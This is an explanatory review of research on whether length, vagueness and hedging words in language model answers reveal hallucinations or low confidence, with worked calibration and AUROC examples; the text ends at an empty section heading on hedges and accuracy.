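# Stylistic signs of uncertainty in language models, and whether preference training removes them

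## What counts as a sign of uncertainty and how it is tested

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, one piece at a time, what is likely to come next. It can answer factual questions using what it learned in training, but when it hasn't learned a fact, it will often write an answer anyway. These false answers, usually called "hallucinations", tend to be as fluent as true ones. Researchers have therefore looked for cues in the text, such as its length or a word like "perhaps", that may indicate the model hasn't learned the relevant fact. Readers can check for these cues in the answer itself, without access to the model or a second source. It is less clear how reliable the cues are, partly because developers later train models on judgments of which answers are better, and that training may change a model's style without changing the facts it has learned.

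Take the question "What is the capital of Switzerland?", which Krahmer and Swerts (2005), in *How Children and Adults Produce and Perceive Uncertainty in Audiovisual Speech*, put to adults in a study of hesitation. Suppose a model might answer it in any of four ways:

- Short and plain: "Zurich."
- Long: "Switzerland is a federal state of 26 cantons with four national languages. Its government and parliament sit in the capital, Bern, which has a well-preserved medieval centre."
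- Vague: "It is a city in the German-speaking part of the country."
- Hedged: "I think it's Bern."

The plain answer is the only false one, and its wording gives no sign of the error. The long answer may be padded to cover a gap in the model's knowledge, or the model may answer everything at that length. The vague answer is true, but it would be equally true if the model were about to name Zurich, so it may hide a gap that a more precise answer would expose. The hedged answer contains a hedge, a word or phrase that expresses doubt, and a reader will infer some doubt from it, though how much is hard to say. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), a review of how people and models express uncertainty, cites experiments in which people took "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%. People also hedge to be polite, especially to a superior, and a model that learned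 from human writing has presumably learned to do the same. The opposite of a hedge is a strengthener, such as "I'm sure"; an answer with neither is a plain statement.

Readers make these inferences because, up to a point, they work on people. According to Krahmer and Swerts, Smith and Clark found in 1993 that speakers who were unsure of an answer paused longer, said "uh" and "um", used rising intonation and added phrases like "I guess". In *The Feeling of Another's Knowing* (1995), Brennan and Williams played recorded responses to listeners, who took a delay before an answer as a sign that the speaker did not know. A delay before a non-answer made listeners think the speaker was more likely to know. Even in people, these cues may track confidence better than accuracy. In *Speech Disfluencies and Hand Gestures as Metacognitive Cues* (2025), Yılmaz, Furman and colleagues asked 50 people 40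 general knowledge questions and found that "uh" and "um" were related to low confidence after answering but not to accuracy. People may also sound unsure to save face in case they are wrong, and *Fillers as Signals* (2014) found far more "um"s when people answered a human than when they answered a computer. A language model has no face to save, so the analogy that it should hesitate as people do needs separate evidence.

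### Error, confidence and tone

An answer can be wrong, the model's confidence in it can be low, and the text can sound unsure. Any of these can easily be true without the others. Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Switzerland and it writes "Zurich." Looking up the capital shows that the answer is wrong, and reading the answer shows that it doesn't sound unsure. To test the model's confidence, one can ask the question several more times. The model might write "Zurich." twenty times out of twenty, or it might write "Bern." on the next try.

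In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) build their method on the second possibility. In their example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes names the right variant of a protein and sometimes a neighbouring one, depending only on the random seed. Repeated sampling exposes errors like this, but not errors that the model makes every time, for instance because its training data contained a common misconception. "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that," Farquhar said in the University of Oxford's announcement (2024).

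A cue such as a hedge can mark an error only if the model's internal state differs between facts it has and facts it lacks, and that difference affects the text. If a model absorbed a false statement as thoroughly as it absorbed true ones, there may be no such difference, and the model may state the false answer in the same tone as a true one. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, call such errors "honest mistakes" and argue that only more knowledge will remove them.

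Apart from misconceptions, models also make high-certainty errors on questions they can answer correctly. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) collected questions that a model answered correctly and consistently when asked directly, then changed the surrounding prompt until the model got some of them wrong. Between 9% and 43% of these errors came with high certainty. The three models had only seven to nine billion parameters, so the exact share may not carry over to larger systems. But *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) also found the same high-certainty errors recurring across different settings, so they are hard to attribute to noise. Some errors therefore probably can't be flagged by any cue of doubt, however accurately the text reflects the model's state.

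### Where the wording comes from

Developers first train a base model only to predict text, mostly from the internet. All later training is called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference training, it learns from judgments of which of two answers is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses those judgments to train a separate reward model that scores answers, then adjusts the language model so that its answers score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs of answers. Finally, in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model works on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics, and is rewarded for correct answers. Models often write a long reasoning trace, the text in which they work towards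 an answer, before giving it.

Each training stage can make "I think" more or less likely without adding or removing any facts about Switzerland. The cleanest way to measure a stage's effect on a cue is therefore to compare the same model before and after that stage, on the same questions.

### Measuring confidence

There is no gauge on a model that reads off its confidence, so researchers estimate it. The estimate that matters most here is sampled confidence, the share of repeated answers to a question that agree with a given claim. In the version that Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, use, the researchers draw *K* further answers to the same question, and a second model judges whether each one contradicts the claim:

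confidence = 1 − (number of contradicting answers ÷ *K*)

If 5 of 20 new answers contradict "Bern", the sampled confidence in "Bern" is 0.75. A vague claim can have high sampled confidence because few answers contradict it. For example, Bern, Zurich and Basel all fit "a city in the German-speaking part of the country". An estimate that takes less compute is the probability that the model assigns to the words of its answer. Stated confidence is the number or phrase that the model produces when someone asks how sure it is. This is also generated text, and it may or may not match the other two measures.

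Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. Writing *p* for the confidence attached to an answer, a model is calibrated if

P(answer is right | confidence = *p*) = *p*

so that answers with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the average mismatch. One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving each bin a weight equal to its share of the answers. Say a model attaches 0.9 to 50 answers, of which 40 are right, and 0.6 to another 50, of which 20 are right. The gaps are 0.1 and 0.2, and the ECE is 0.15.

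A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Yona and colleagues point out that a model could assign 0.6 to every answer, be right 60% of the time, and be perfectly calibrated. The model in the last paragraph also gets 60 of its 100 answers right. It is less well calibrated, but its confidence is far more useful because most of its wrong answers are in the lower bin.

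### A worked example

A cue is useful to readers if it helps them tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 40 wrong, and hedges on 20 of the wrong answers and 6 of the right ones.

| | Wrong | Right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 20 | 6 | 26 |
| Not hedged | 20 | 54 | 74 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The model hedges on half of its wrong answers (20 of 40) and a tenth of its right ones (6 of 60). A hedge is therefore five times as common on a wrong answer as on a right one, which is a likelihood ratio of 0.5 ÷ 0.1 = 5. It raises the odds that an answer is wrong from 40 to 60 to 200 to 60, a probability of 77%. This matches the table, where 20 of the 26 hedged answers are wrong. Of the 74 answers without a hedge, 20 are wrong, or 27%. The absence of a hedge is mildly reassuring, but half the errors are still in that group.

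AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a signal ranks a random wrong answer as more doubtful than a random right one, with ties counting half. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect signal scores 1. Here there are 40 × 60 = 2,400 pairs of one wrong and one right answer. In 20 × 54 = 1,080 of them, only the wrong answer has a hedge, so the cue ranks the pair correctly. In 20 × 6 = 120, only the right answer has one, so the cue ranks the pair incorrectly. The other 1,200 pairs are ties and contribute 600. The AUROC is (1,080 + 600) ÷ 2,400 = 0.70.

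Changing the questions affects these numbers differently. If the model gets only 10 of 100 answers wrong on an easier set but hedges at the same rates as before, it hedges on 5 wrong answers and 9 right ones. The likelihood ratio is still 5 and the AUROC is still 0.70, but a hedged answer is wrong only 36% of the time. Whether hedged answers are usually wrong therefore depends on the questions, so anyone who reports that result has to specify which questions were used.

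Yona and colleagues review published results for confidence signals on factual questions and find that most AUROCs lie between 0.70 and 0.85, so the hedge in this example, at 0.70, would be at the low end of the normal range. In their simulation, a model that is wrong 25% of the time and has a well-calibrated signal with an AUROC of 0.71 can reduce its error rate to 5% by withholding its doubtful answers, but it also has to withhold 52% of its correct ones. That share is still about 28% at an AUROC of 0.85 and becomes negligible only from about 0.95.

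Researchers can also use AUROC to compare visible signs of uncertainty with signals inside the model. As a model processes text, it represents each piece as a long list of numbers, called its hidden state. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, trained to read some property from those numbers. To train a probe to detect errors, researchers run the model on many questions, save the hidden state at a fixed point (such as the last word of the answer), and mark each answer right or wrong. They then fit a weight to each number in the list so that the weighted sum is high for wrong answers and low for right ones. With thousands of weights, a probe can fit its training examples by chance, so only its score on held-out data, meaning questions not used in the fitting, shows whether it works.

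Held-out questions from the same collection are a fairly weak test. A probe might have learned that the model tends to get questions about minor footballers wrong, which would be useless on medical questions. A stricter test uses a different kind of task, and cues need it as much as probes do. If a researcher finds that answers of more than thirty words are suspect on one set of questions, that threshold has to hold on another set too.

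### How a cue can fail

A cue can become too rare to flag most errors even if it is just as reliable when it appears. If the 26 hedges in the example were spread over 1,000 answers, 400 of them wrong, with 20 hedges on wrong answers and 6 on right ones, a hedged answer would still be wrong 77% of the time and the likelihood ratio would still be 5. But 380 errors would carry no hedge, and the AUROC would fall to 0.52. Preference training would have this effect if it rewarded plain statements over hedged ones. Hedges were also rare in a test that Columbia Journalism Review ran in March 2025, which Ulmer and colleagues recount. When given snippets of news articles to identify, ChatGPT answered wrongly 67% of the time, hedged in 7.5% of its responses and never declined to answer. Even if every hedge fell on a wrong answer, almost nine in ten errors had none.

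A cue that appears in every answer can't separate right answers from wrong ones. If a model hedges on all 100 answers and 40 are wrong, hedging has an AUROC of 0.5. Saying "I'm about 60% sure" every time would be calibrated, but the AUROC would still be 0.5.

The remaining failure is harder to spot because the cue appears in some answers and not others, as an informative cue would. Suppose the model hedges on 10 of the 40 wrong answers and 15 of the 60 right ones. Both are a quarter, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the hedge is independent of what the model knows. Politeness could produce this pattern, as could fine-tuning on example answers whose hedges match gaps in someone else's knowledge. Yona and colleagues worry about a subtler version, in which a model learns a rule such as hedging whenever a question mentions something obscure. That rule would score well above chance on most test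 sets, since models get obscure questions wrong more often. To distinguish it from hedging that depends on the model's own state, an experimenter needs obscure questions that the model can answer and familiar-looking ones that it cannot.

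## Length and vagueness in short factual answers

Length is the easiest cue to check because it only requires counting words. In *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024) ran the first systematic test of whether a model's longer answers are more often wrong, using 14 models and questions from five datasets. Qasper has questions about research papers, NarrativeQA about books and film scripts, and LongBench about facts scattered over several passages. NQ30 places the answer in the middle of 30 documents, and MMLU consists of exam questions, with the multiple-choice options given only as hints. In every dataset except MMLU, the model has a source text to read, so an error may mean that it failed to find a fact rather than that it never learned the fact.

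Zhang and colleagues kept only questions with reference answers of one to three words and told the models to reply with a single phrase. They counted any answer of more than three tokens (words or pieces of words) as verbose. Their name for the behaviour is "verbosity compensation", because they liken it to the way people hesitate when unsure. To measure its link with error, they took the gap in recall:

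Δ = average recall of concise answers − average recall of verbose answers

Recall is the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the model's answer. A longer answer is more likely to include those words, so recall favours verbose answers, which makes a positive gap more convincing.

Despite the instruction, the models gave verbose answers to about a third of the questions. Llama-3-70B had the lowest rate, at 14%. Zhang and colleagues report the highest rate, 74%, for Mistral-7B, but this is probably a mistake, because its rates on the five datasets are all below 64% and average about 54%. Their headline figure of 50% for GPT-4 is GPT-4o's rate on NarrativeQA alone; GPT-4o's average across the datasets is 29%.

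Concise answers had higher recall than verbose answers in 63 of the 70 model-dataset pairs, and the average gap was 12 points. The largest gap was 27.6 points, for Llama-3-70B on Qasper, where recall was 56% for concise answers and 28% for verbose ones. Verbose answers did better in the other seven pairs, by as much as 9 points for Gemini 1.5 Flash on NarrativeQA.

Verbosity misses most of Llama-3-70B's errors on Qasper, despite a recall gap of 27.6 points between concise and verbose answers, because only 14% of its answers were verbose. As a rough estimate, if recall is treated as the share of answers that are right, 100 answers would include 14 verbose ones, 10 of them wrong, and 86 concise ones, 38 of them wrong. Verbosity would then flag 10 of the 48 wrong answers and 4 of the 52 right ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of 2.7 and an AUROC of 0.57. The same estimate gives an AUROC of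 0.61 for Mistral-7B, which had a smaller gap of 23 points but was verbose far more often.

Even a weak signal can be useful if it costs nothing. Zhang and colleagues got better results for the same money when they passed Mistral-7B's verbose answers on to GPT-4o than when they chose answers at random or by high perplexity. Perplexity is higher when a model assigns a lower probability to its own words.

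They then read through verbose answers that were not fully right and sorted them into five types:

- Ambiguity: asked for the size of a dataset with 3,029 items, a model replied "It is very large".
- Enumeration: asked which costumes some teenagers have to wear (bunny costumes), a model replied "Pig, donkey, rabbit".
- Repetition: the model restates part of the question.
- Detail: the model adds facts that nobody asked for, such as a runner's time after the runner's name.
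- Format: the model adds quotation marks or other symbols.

An ambiguous answer avoids any claim that could easily be false, and a list improves the odds that one item is right, so both look like ways to hide a lack of knowledge. Repetition and formatting could just as well be habits. The mix of types varied a lot. For Gemini 1.5 Flash, 68% of the sorted answers on MMLU repeated the question, while the most common type on Qasper was enumeration, at 48%. Zhang and colleagues sorted only answers with errors, so their counts can't show whether any type is rarer among right answers.

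### How doubt could lengthen an answer

Zhang and colleagues trace the extra words to the first token. When a model has the answer, it gives almost all of the probability to the answer's first token. Asked for a sample size, which was 34,432, Llama-3-8B gave "34" a probability of 0.98. Asked for an average sentence length, which was 15.5 words, it gave "Average" 0.48, an opening quotation mark 0.29 and "15" 0.18. "Average" is a safe start because it fits whatever number follows, but it isn't a complete answer, so the model went on to write "Average sentence length: 16.5 words".

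Across all five datasets, the models' measured uncertainty also rose with the length of their answers. The account of the first token, though, rests on a few examples from one model on one dataset, and another of the paper's results fits it less well. Cutting Llama-3-8B's verbose answers off after four tokens lowered recall by less than two points. If safe openings often delayed a right answer, recall should have fallen further. When a verbose answer was right, the right words usually seem to have come before the padding.

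*The First Token Knows* (Gabriel and Wang, 2026) provides better evidence that the first token carries information about errors. Gabriel and Wang tested three models with seven to eight billion parameters on general knowledge questions. At the first token with content, after any opening like "Answer:", they measured how concentrated the model's probability was among the 100 most likely tokens. The score is 1 if one token has all the probability and 0 if all 100 are equally likely. It predicted errors with an average AUROC of 0.82, slightly better than checking whether ten further answers agreed in meaning (0.79).

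Gabriel and Wang also found that answers with less certain starts tended to be longer, but the correlations with this score were only between −0.11 and −0.25, and they shrank to between −0.02 and −0.18 once they controlled for whether the answer was right. So a less certain start probably lengthens an answer a little. For anyone who can see the token probabilities, they are a much better measure of uncertainty than length.

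### Length as a hallucination detector

Researchers have built many hallucination detectors, which score an answer for how likely it is to be false. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared several of them with plain length. Two models answered questions from three standard collections after seeing five example answers, and GPT-4o-mini judged which answers were right. The AUROCs, averaged over the collections, were:

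| Signal | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Length of one answer | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Average length of several answers | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Spread in length of several answers | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Perplexity | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Eigenscore | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.77 | 0.73 |

Length-normalised entropy averages the model's uncertainty over several sampled answers, and Eigenscore compares the hidden states of those answers. Semantic entropy, the method of Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, measures how much the answers differ in meaning. The length of one answer is the only signal in the table that a reader can see. Length was the weakest signal for Llama, but for Mistral it beat perplexity and length-normalised entropy and tied with Eigenscore. Semantic entropy had a higher average than length for both models, though length matched or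 beat it on individual collections.

Eigenscore may itself largely measure length, since its correlation with length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral. The experiment also counted refusals as errors, which probably made length a better predictor of error, because a refusal such as "I don't know the answer to that" is longer than most answers to a trivia question.

Many earlier evaluations did without a judge and marked answers by their word overlap with a reference. This can create a link between length and error where none exists. A common measure, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that the answer and the reference share in the same order. Dividing the length of that sequence by the number of words in the reference gives recall, and dividing it by the number of words in the answer gives precision. The score combines them:

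F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Studies often mark an answer wrong if its score is below 0.3. If the reference is "Bern", the answer "Bern" scores 1. The answer "The capital of Switzerland is Bern" has a recall of 1 but a precision of 1/6, so it scores 0.29 and counts as wrong. With a one-word reference, every answer of six or more words fails, even if it is true.

Any detector that favours short answers will look good under this marking scheme. *The Illusion of Progress* demonstrated the effect by repeating sentences in Mistral's answers. The facts stayed the same, but four repetitions raised the measured AUROC on one dataset from 0.85 to 0.96.

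Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, proved that marking errors independent of a signal push its AUROC towards 0.5 but on average leave the ranking of signals intact. They also showed that if the marking errors and the signal both depend on length, the AUROC can be too high or too low, and the ranking can change. In their tests on four models and four datasets, plain length was competitive when answers were marked by word overlap, but came last when a model judged them. The length of a single answer also came last for Llama in *The Illusion of Progress*, so the two papers conflict less than they seem to.

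Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by using recall alone, which does not penalise extra words but does penalise synonyms. The answer "Pig, donkey, rabbit" gets no credit for "rabbit" because the reference has "bunny".

### Controls for difficulty and instructions

Even with fair marking, length may depend more on the question than on what the model knows. Hard questions may call for longer answers and also produce more errors. Zhang and colleagues tried to address this by pooling the answers of all 14 models, so that the same questions had both concise and verbose answers. Gaps of 6 to 16 points remained. But hard questions still contribute more than their share of both verbose answers and errors. Zhang and colleagues do not report comparing answers within each question, which would control for this.

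*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) has a better control because it ranks each reply by length against other replies by the same model to the same instruction. Shorter replies went with better results on five of six tasks. However, the tasks are conversations of several turns, and the proposed explanation is that longer replies contain more assumptions, which cause mistakes in later turns. If so, length helps cause the errors and need not reflect doubt.

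*Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) also compares pairs of answers to the same question, with the same source text. Across 15,443 pairs about financial filings, the false answers average 76.5 words and the true ones 35.0. The pairs come from an existing dataset, so the difference may only reflect how its makers produced the false answers.

Long answers can also be wrong more often even when the model is not uncertain, because they contain more claims and graders often count an answer as wrong if any claim in it is wrong. If each claim independently has a 10% chance of being false, an answer with one claim is wrong 10% of the time and an answer with seven claims is wrong 52% of the time.

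Both problems appear in *HalluCXR* (Wang and Li, 2026), a medical test in which six models answered three kinds of query about 856 chest X-rays. Outputs with errors averaged 1,297 characters, compared with 402 for those without, and length predicted errors with an AUROC of up to 0.91. But much of this link may come from the kind of query. Replies to yes-or-no questions were about 300 characters long and had error rates of 21% to 65%, while replies to requests for a differential diagnosis (a list of possible explanations) were about 1,900 characters long and had error rates of 79% to 99%.

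*Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability* (Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) tested length as a proxy for confidence, using 34 models' responses to 169 multiple-choice radiology questions. The median length was 280 tokens for correct responses and 256 for incorrect ones. When the models also received a report with retrieved evidence, the medians were 660 and 668. The effect sizes correspond to AUROCs of 0.48 and 0.50 for length as a sign of error, so length was no better than chance at identifying errors in this setting.

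The radiology test could hide a link between length and wrong answers within single models, for two reasons. First, it pools 34 models, and some models habitually write more than others. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) found that many add context and restatements even where a short answer is enough, with large differences between models. If the more accurate models also write more, that could cancel out a tendency of each model to write more when it is wrong. Second, the questions are multiple-choice, which leaves no room for a vague answer or a list, so the test measures the length of the explanation.

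Length may be informative mainly when a model has been told to be brief, because extra words then depart from what the user asked for. The exact wording of the instruction seems to matter less. Zhang and colleagues tried three wordings with Llama-3-8B, and the gap stayed between 12 and 18 points on MMLU and between 4 and 10 on Qasper. None of these studies tested the effect of the instruction directly by asking a model the same questions with and without it.

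All 14 models in Zhang and colleagues' experiment had already been through post-training, so we can't tell from the results whether post-training creates the link between length and error or weakens it. If preference training makes all answers longer, as raters' preference for length would suggest, a fixed word-count threshold would soon be out of date.

### A day, a year or a century

A model that is unsure of a date can give the year or the century instead. Yona (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, points out that "August 4, 1961" and "1961" both correctly answer when Barack Obama was born, but standard tests accept only one level of detail. Yona's scoring accepts several. Under this scoring, a method that samples several answers and returns the most specific answer consistent with them gained nearly 20 points of accuracy on average.

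By default, models rarely adjust their answers in this way. Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, asked four models for the birth and death dates of prominent people and accepted any correct date, however coarse. They then told the models to give a coarser answer when unsure of the details. Finally, they reduced every date to one fixed level of detail themselves.

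| Model | Usual answers | With the instruction | Cut to a fixed level |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B | 14% | 14% | 87% (century) |
| Ministral 3 3B | 38% | 39% | 75% (year) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 61% | 62% | 84% (year) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 50% | 57% | 83% (year) |

In nearly 60% of Ministral's wrong dates, the year was correct, but the model still gave a day and a month. A precise date from these models is therefore poor evidence that they know it, and vague answers are too rare to reveal most of their errors. Training may encourage this precision, since developers often instruct raters to prefer specific answers, according to *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026).

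Errors also concentrate in the details. Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025) labelled the false parts of 157 biographies written by ChatGPT in *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?* In these biographies, 36% of numbers were false, compared with 12% of prepositions and similar words. The error rate was 9% in the first six words of a sentence and 36% in the last six.

Ellinger and Groh went on to train the models to be vague when unsure. They sampled 20 answers to each question and looked for the most precise value that at least 16 of them shared. If the answers disagreed on Einstein's birthday but agreed on 1879, the model learned to answer "1879". If they shared nothing, it learned to say that it didn't know. To score the results, they gave a correct date credit for how far it narrows down a span of 1,000 years:

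credit = log(1,000 years ÷ remaining interval) ÷ log(1,000 years ÷ 1 day)

A correct answer scores 1 for an exact date, 0.54 for a year, 0.36 for a decade and 0.18 for a century. A wrong answer scores −1, and no answer scores 0. Training raised Ministral's average score from −0.24 to 0.30. Cutting all its dates to the year would have given 0.15, so the trained model was doing more than being vague about everything. Qwen also beat the best fixed level of precision, LFM roughly matched it, and Gemma did worse.

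On three further datasets with other kinds of question, all four models also gave coarser answers more often where their original confidence had been low, although the strength of the effect varied widely. The odds of a coarser answer were 11 times as high at low confidence as at high confidence for Qwen on one dataset, but only 1.3 times as high for LFM on another. Gemma also often gave a wrong answer where it had previously admitted that it did not know.

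After such training, a vague answer suggests low confidence, but it may not suggest error. The answer "1879" is more likely to be right than a guess at the exact day. Whether a vague answer counts as an error depends on how much detail the question requires. Zhang and colleagues gave "It is very large" no credit because the reference answer was a number, whereas a scheme like Yona's could accept a coarse answer as true. Readers can take a vague answer as a sign that the detail is missing.

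Vagueness is also harder to measure than length. Two annotators compared pairs of answers for Ellinger and Groh, judging which was more specific or giving another verdict, such as a tie. They agreed only 68% of the time. Word count matched their final verdicts better than Granuscore, an automatic measure of specificity (Ellinger, Fichtl and colleagues, *Granuscore*, 2026), and a combination of the two did best. But specificity doesn't always increase with length. Kapur, Hawkins and Kreiss found in *When More Words Say Less* (2026) that asking GPT-4o-mini to be as concise as possible made its image descriptions shorter and slightly more specific.

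### Readers' trust in long answers

Readers tend to take length as a sign that an answer is correct. In an experiment in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), participants read a model's answers with explanations of three lengths and three degrees of expressed certainty. Longer explanations made them more confident in the answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

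*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) compared model answers with and without an explanation. Explanations made participants rely more on the model, whether it was right or wrong. When the model gave a wrong answer with an explanation, only 17% of participants' own answers were correct. One participant wrote, "One sentence answers felt incomplete."

Some of this preference may be for information rather than length. Kapur and colleagues found that 30 people shown pairs of image descriptions preferred specific descriptions to padded ones of the same length. But a false detail looks as informative as a true one to someone who can't check it. In the experiment with three degrees of certainty, explanations containing "I am not sure" lowered participants' confidence in the answer, whichever model had written it.

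## Hedging words and the model's own confidence

Readers trust an answer less when it contains "I am not sure", so it matters whether the model's confidence really is lower when it writes those words. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, devised the test on which several later studies build. They score each claim in an answer twice. Its decisiveness is the probability that a reader would give to the claim from its wording alone, which they estimate with another model. Its confidence is sampled confidence, from 20 further answers to the same question. The closer the two are, the more faithfully the wording expresses the model's confidence:

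faithfulness = 1 − |decisiveness − confidence|

Suppose the sampled confidence in "Bern" is 0.75. If a reader would take "I think it's Bern" to mean that Bern is 80% likely, the faithfulness of that answer is 0.95. The plain statement "It's Bern" has a decisiveness of 1, so its faithfulness is only 0.75.

If a model never hedges, its average faithfulness equals its average confidence, so it would score well on easy questions. To remove this advantage, Yona, Aharoni and Geva sort the answers into ten bins by confidence and weight the bins equally. A model that never hedges then scores 0.5, and a model whose hedging perfectly matches its confidence scores 1.

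They tested five GPT and Gemini models on two collections of factual questions. With an ordinary prompt, none of the models hedged, even where their repeated answers conflicted, and their scores were between 0.52 and 0.57. When the prompt told the models to hedge if uncertain, the best scores were 0.63 for GPT-4 and 0.70 for Gemini Ultra. In their 2026 paper, Yona and colleagues put the typical range for leading models at 0.5 to 0.7.

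A score above 0.5 doesn't show that hedges track confidence, though. People read "likely" as a probability of about 0.7, and a model that attached "likely" to every claim would score 0.71. A model that always sounded 50% sure would score 0.75, which is higher than any model in the 2024 test. The wording wouldn't depend on the model's confidence in either case. Some of the improvement may therefore come from hedging more in general. Yona, Aharoni and Geva's plots support this, since decisiveness and confidence were only weakly correlated even in two of the best results.

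A faithfully worded claim can also be false. If a model is confident of a misconception, stating it plainly scores better on the test than hedging it. Yona, Aharoni and Geva accept this because hedging according to accuracy would require a model to distinguish its false claims from its true ones. A model that couldn't do this would have to hedge every claim equally.

### Marker internal confidence

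The faithfulness test assumes that models use hedges as people do. But a model might write "perhaps" only when it is very confident, and the word would still be informative to anyone who knew this. Liu and Cohan tested for this kind of private but consistent usage in 13 models on 11 datasets. They call the confidence that goes with a hedge its marker internal confidence (MIC), and they measure it in four steps:

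1. They tell the model to answer briefly and to show its level of uncertainty by "precisely hedging", with at most one hedge per sentence.
2. A second model picks out the hedge in each sentence and groups variants such as "possible" and "possibly". Sentences without a hedge form a group of their own.
3. They estimate the sampled confidence of each sentence from 20 further answers, counting an unclear case as half a contradiction.
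4. They average the confidence of all the sentences that contain the same hedge.

Suppose a model writes "I think" in three sentences, and 5, 2 and 11 of the 20 new answers contradict them, respectively. The confidences are 0.75, 0.90 and 0.45, so the MIC of "I think" is their mean, 0.70. It would be the same if all three sentences were false.

Liu and Cohan test whether a hedge's MIC holds by comparing it with the confidence of new sentences that contain the same hedge. If the MIC of "I think" is 0.70 and two new "I think" sentences have confidences of 0.60 and 0.90, the errors are 0.10 and 0.20, which average 0.15. For GPT-5, the average error was 0.11 on new questions from the same dataset and 0.26 on questions from other datasets. All 13 models had larger errors on other datasets, but the size of the increase varied widely. The error rose from 0.16 to 0.29 for Llama-3.1-8B but only from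 0.11 to 0.13 for Qwen3-32B.

A small error doesn't prove that a hedge is informative, because Liu and Cohan's measures don't compare it with the error from ignoring the hedge and guessing the task's average confidence. Gemini-3.1-Pro had the smallest errors, 0.08 and 0.12, but its hedges barely differed from one another in MIC.

Qwen3-32B's values depend a lot on the task. PopQA asks about people and works, many of them obscure. HaluEval asks whether a given answer contains a hallucination, MMLU consists of exam questions, and SciQ covers school science.

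| Hedge | PopQA | HaluEval | MMLU | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| probably | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| likely | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| presumably | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| might | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| possibly | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

"Possibly" signals more confidence on SciQ than "probably" does on PopQA. For seven of the 13 models, the correlation between a hedge's MIC and the model's accuracy across datasets was above 0.6, so the meaning of a hedge seems to depend on how difficult the task is. A reader who takes "likely" to mean 70% would estimate Qwen's confidence about right on PopQA but much too low on SciQ. Step 1 may explain part of this, because the instruction also asked the model to "provide only your hedged answer", which may have led it to hedge when it had no doubt.

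Even within one task, a hedge is a weak indicator of the model's confidence in a particular sentence. On PopQA, the confidence of "probably" sentences had a standard deviation of 0.18, larger than the gap of 0.16 between the averages for "probably" and "possibly". In one of Liu and Cohan's examples, Qwen wrote that it was "uncertain" that a handball player was born in Belgrade, but its confidence in the sentence was 1.00, although the MIC of "uncertain" on that dataset was 0.35.

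### The ranking of hedges

A hedge could still be useful if its rank held across tasks, so that "probably" always went with more confidence than "possibly". The ranks do appear to hold. Liu and Cohan ranked each model's hedges by MIC on every dataset and compared the rankings in pairs. The average rank correlation was 0.86 for Gemini-2.5-Flash and 0.88 for Qwen3-32B, where 1 means the same order every time.

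But these rankings include the group of sentences without a hedge. When Liu and Cohan left that group out, the correlation fell to 0.39 for Gemini-2.5-Flash, to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, and from 0.76 to 0.03 for Gemini-3-Flash. Only Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.3-70B had correlations as high as before or higher.

One group can have this much influence because each model has few hedges that are common enough to rank. Suppose the order of four hedges on one task is unrelated to their order on another, so their rank correlation is 0. Adding a fifth entry that ranks first on both tasks raises the correlation to 0.5, even though the order of the other four hasn't changed.

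A reader can therefore learn more from whether a sentence has a hedge than from which hedge it has. The five hedges in the table above keep roughly the same order, so a large change, such as from "probably" to "possibly", may still reflect lower confidence in that model. Smaller differences probably don't, and for some models even the presence of a hedge isn't a reliable sign of lower confidence. On SciQ, GPT-5's average confidence was 0.74 for plain statements and 0.81 for sentences with "most likely".

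### Hedges and accuracy

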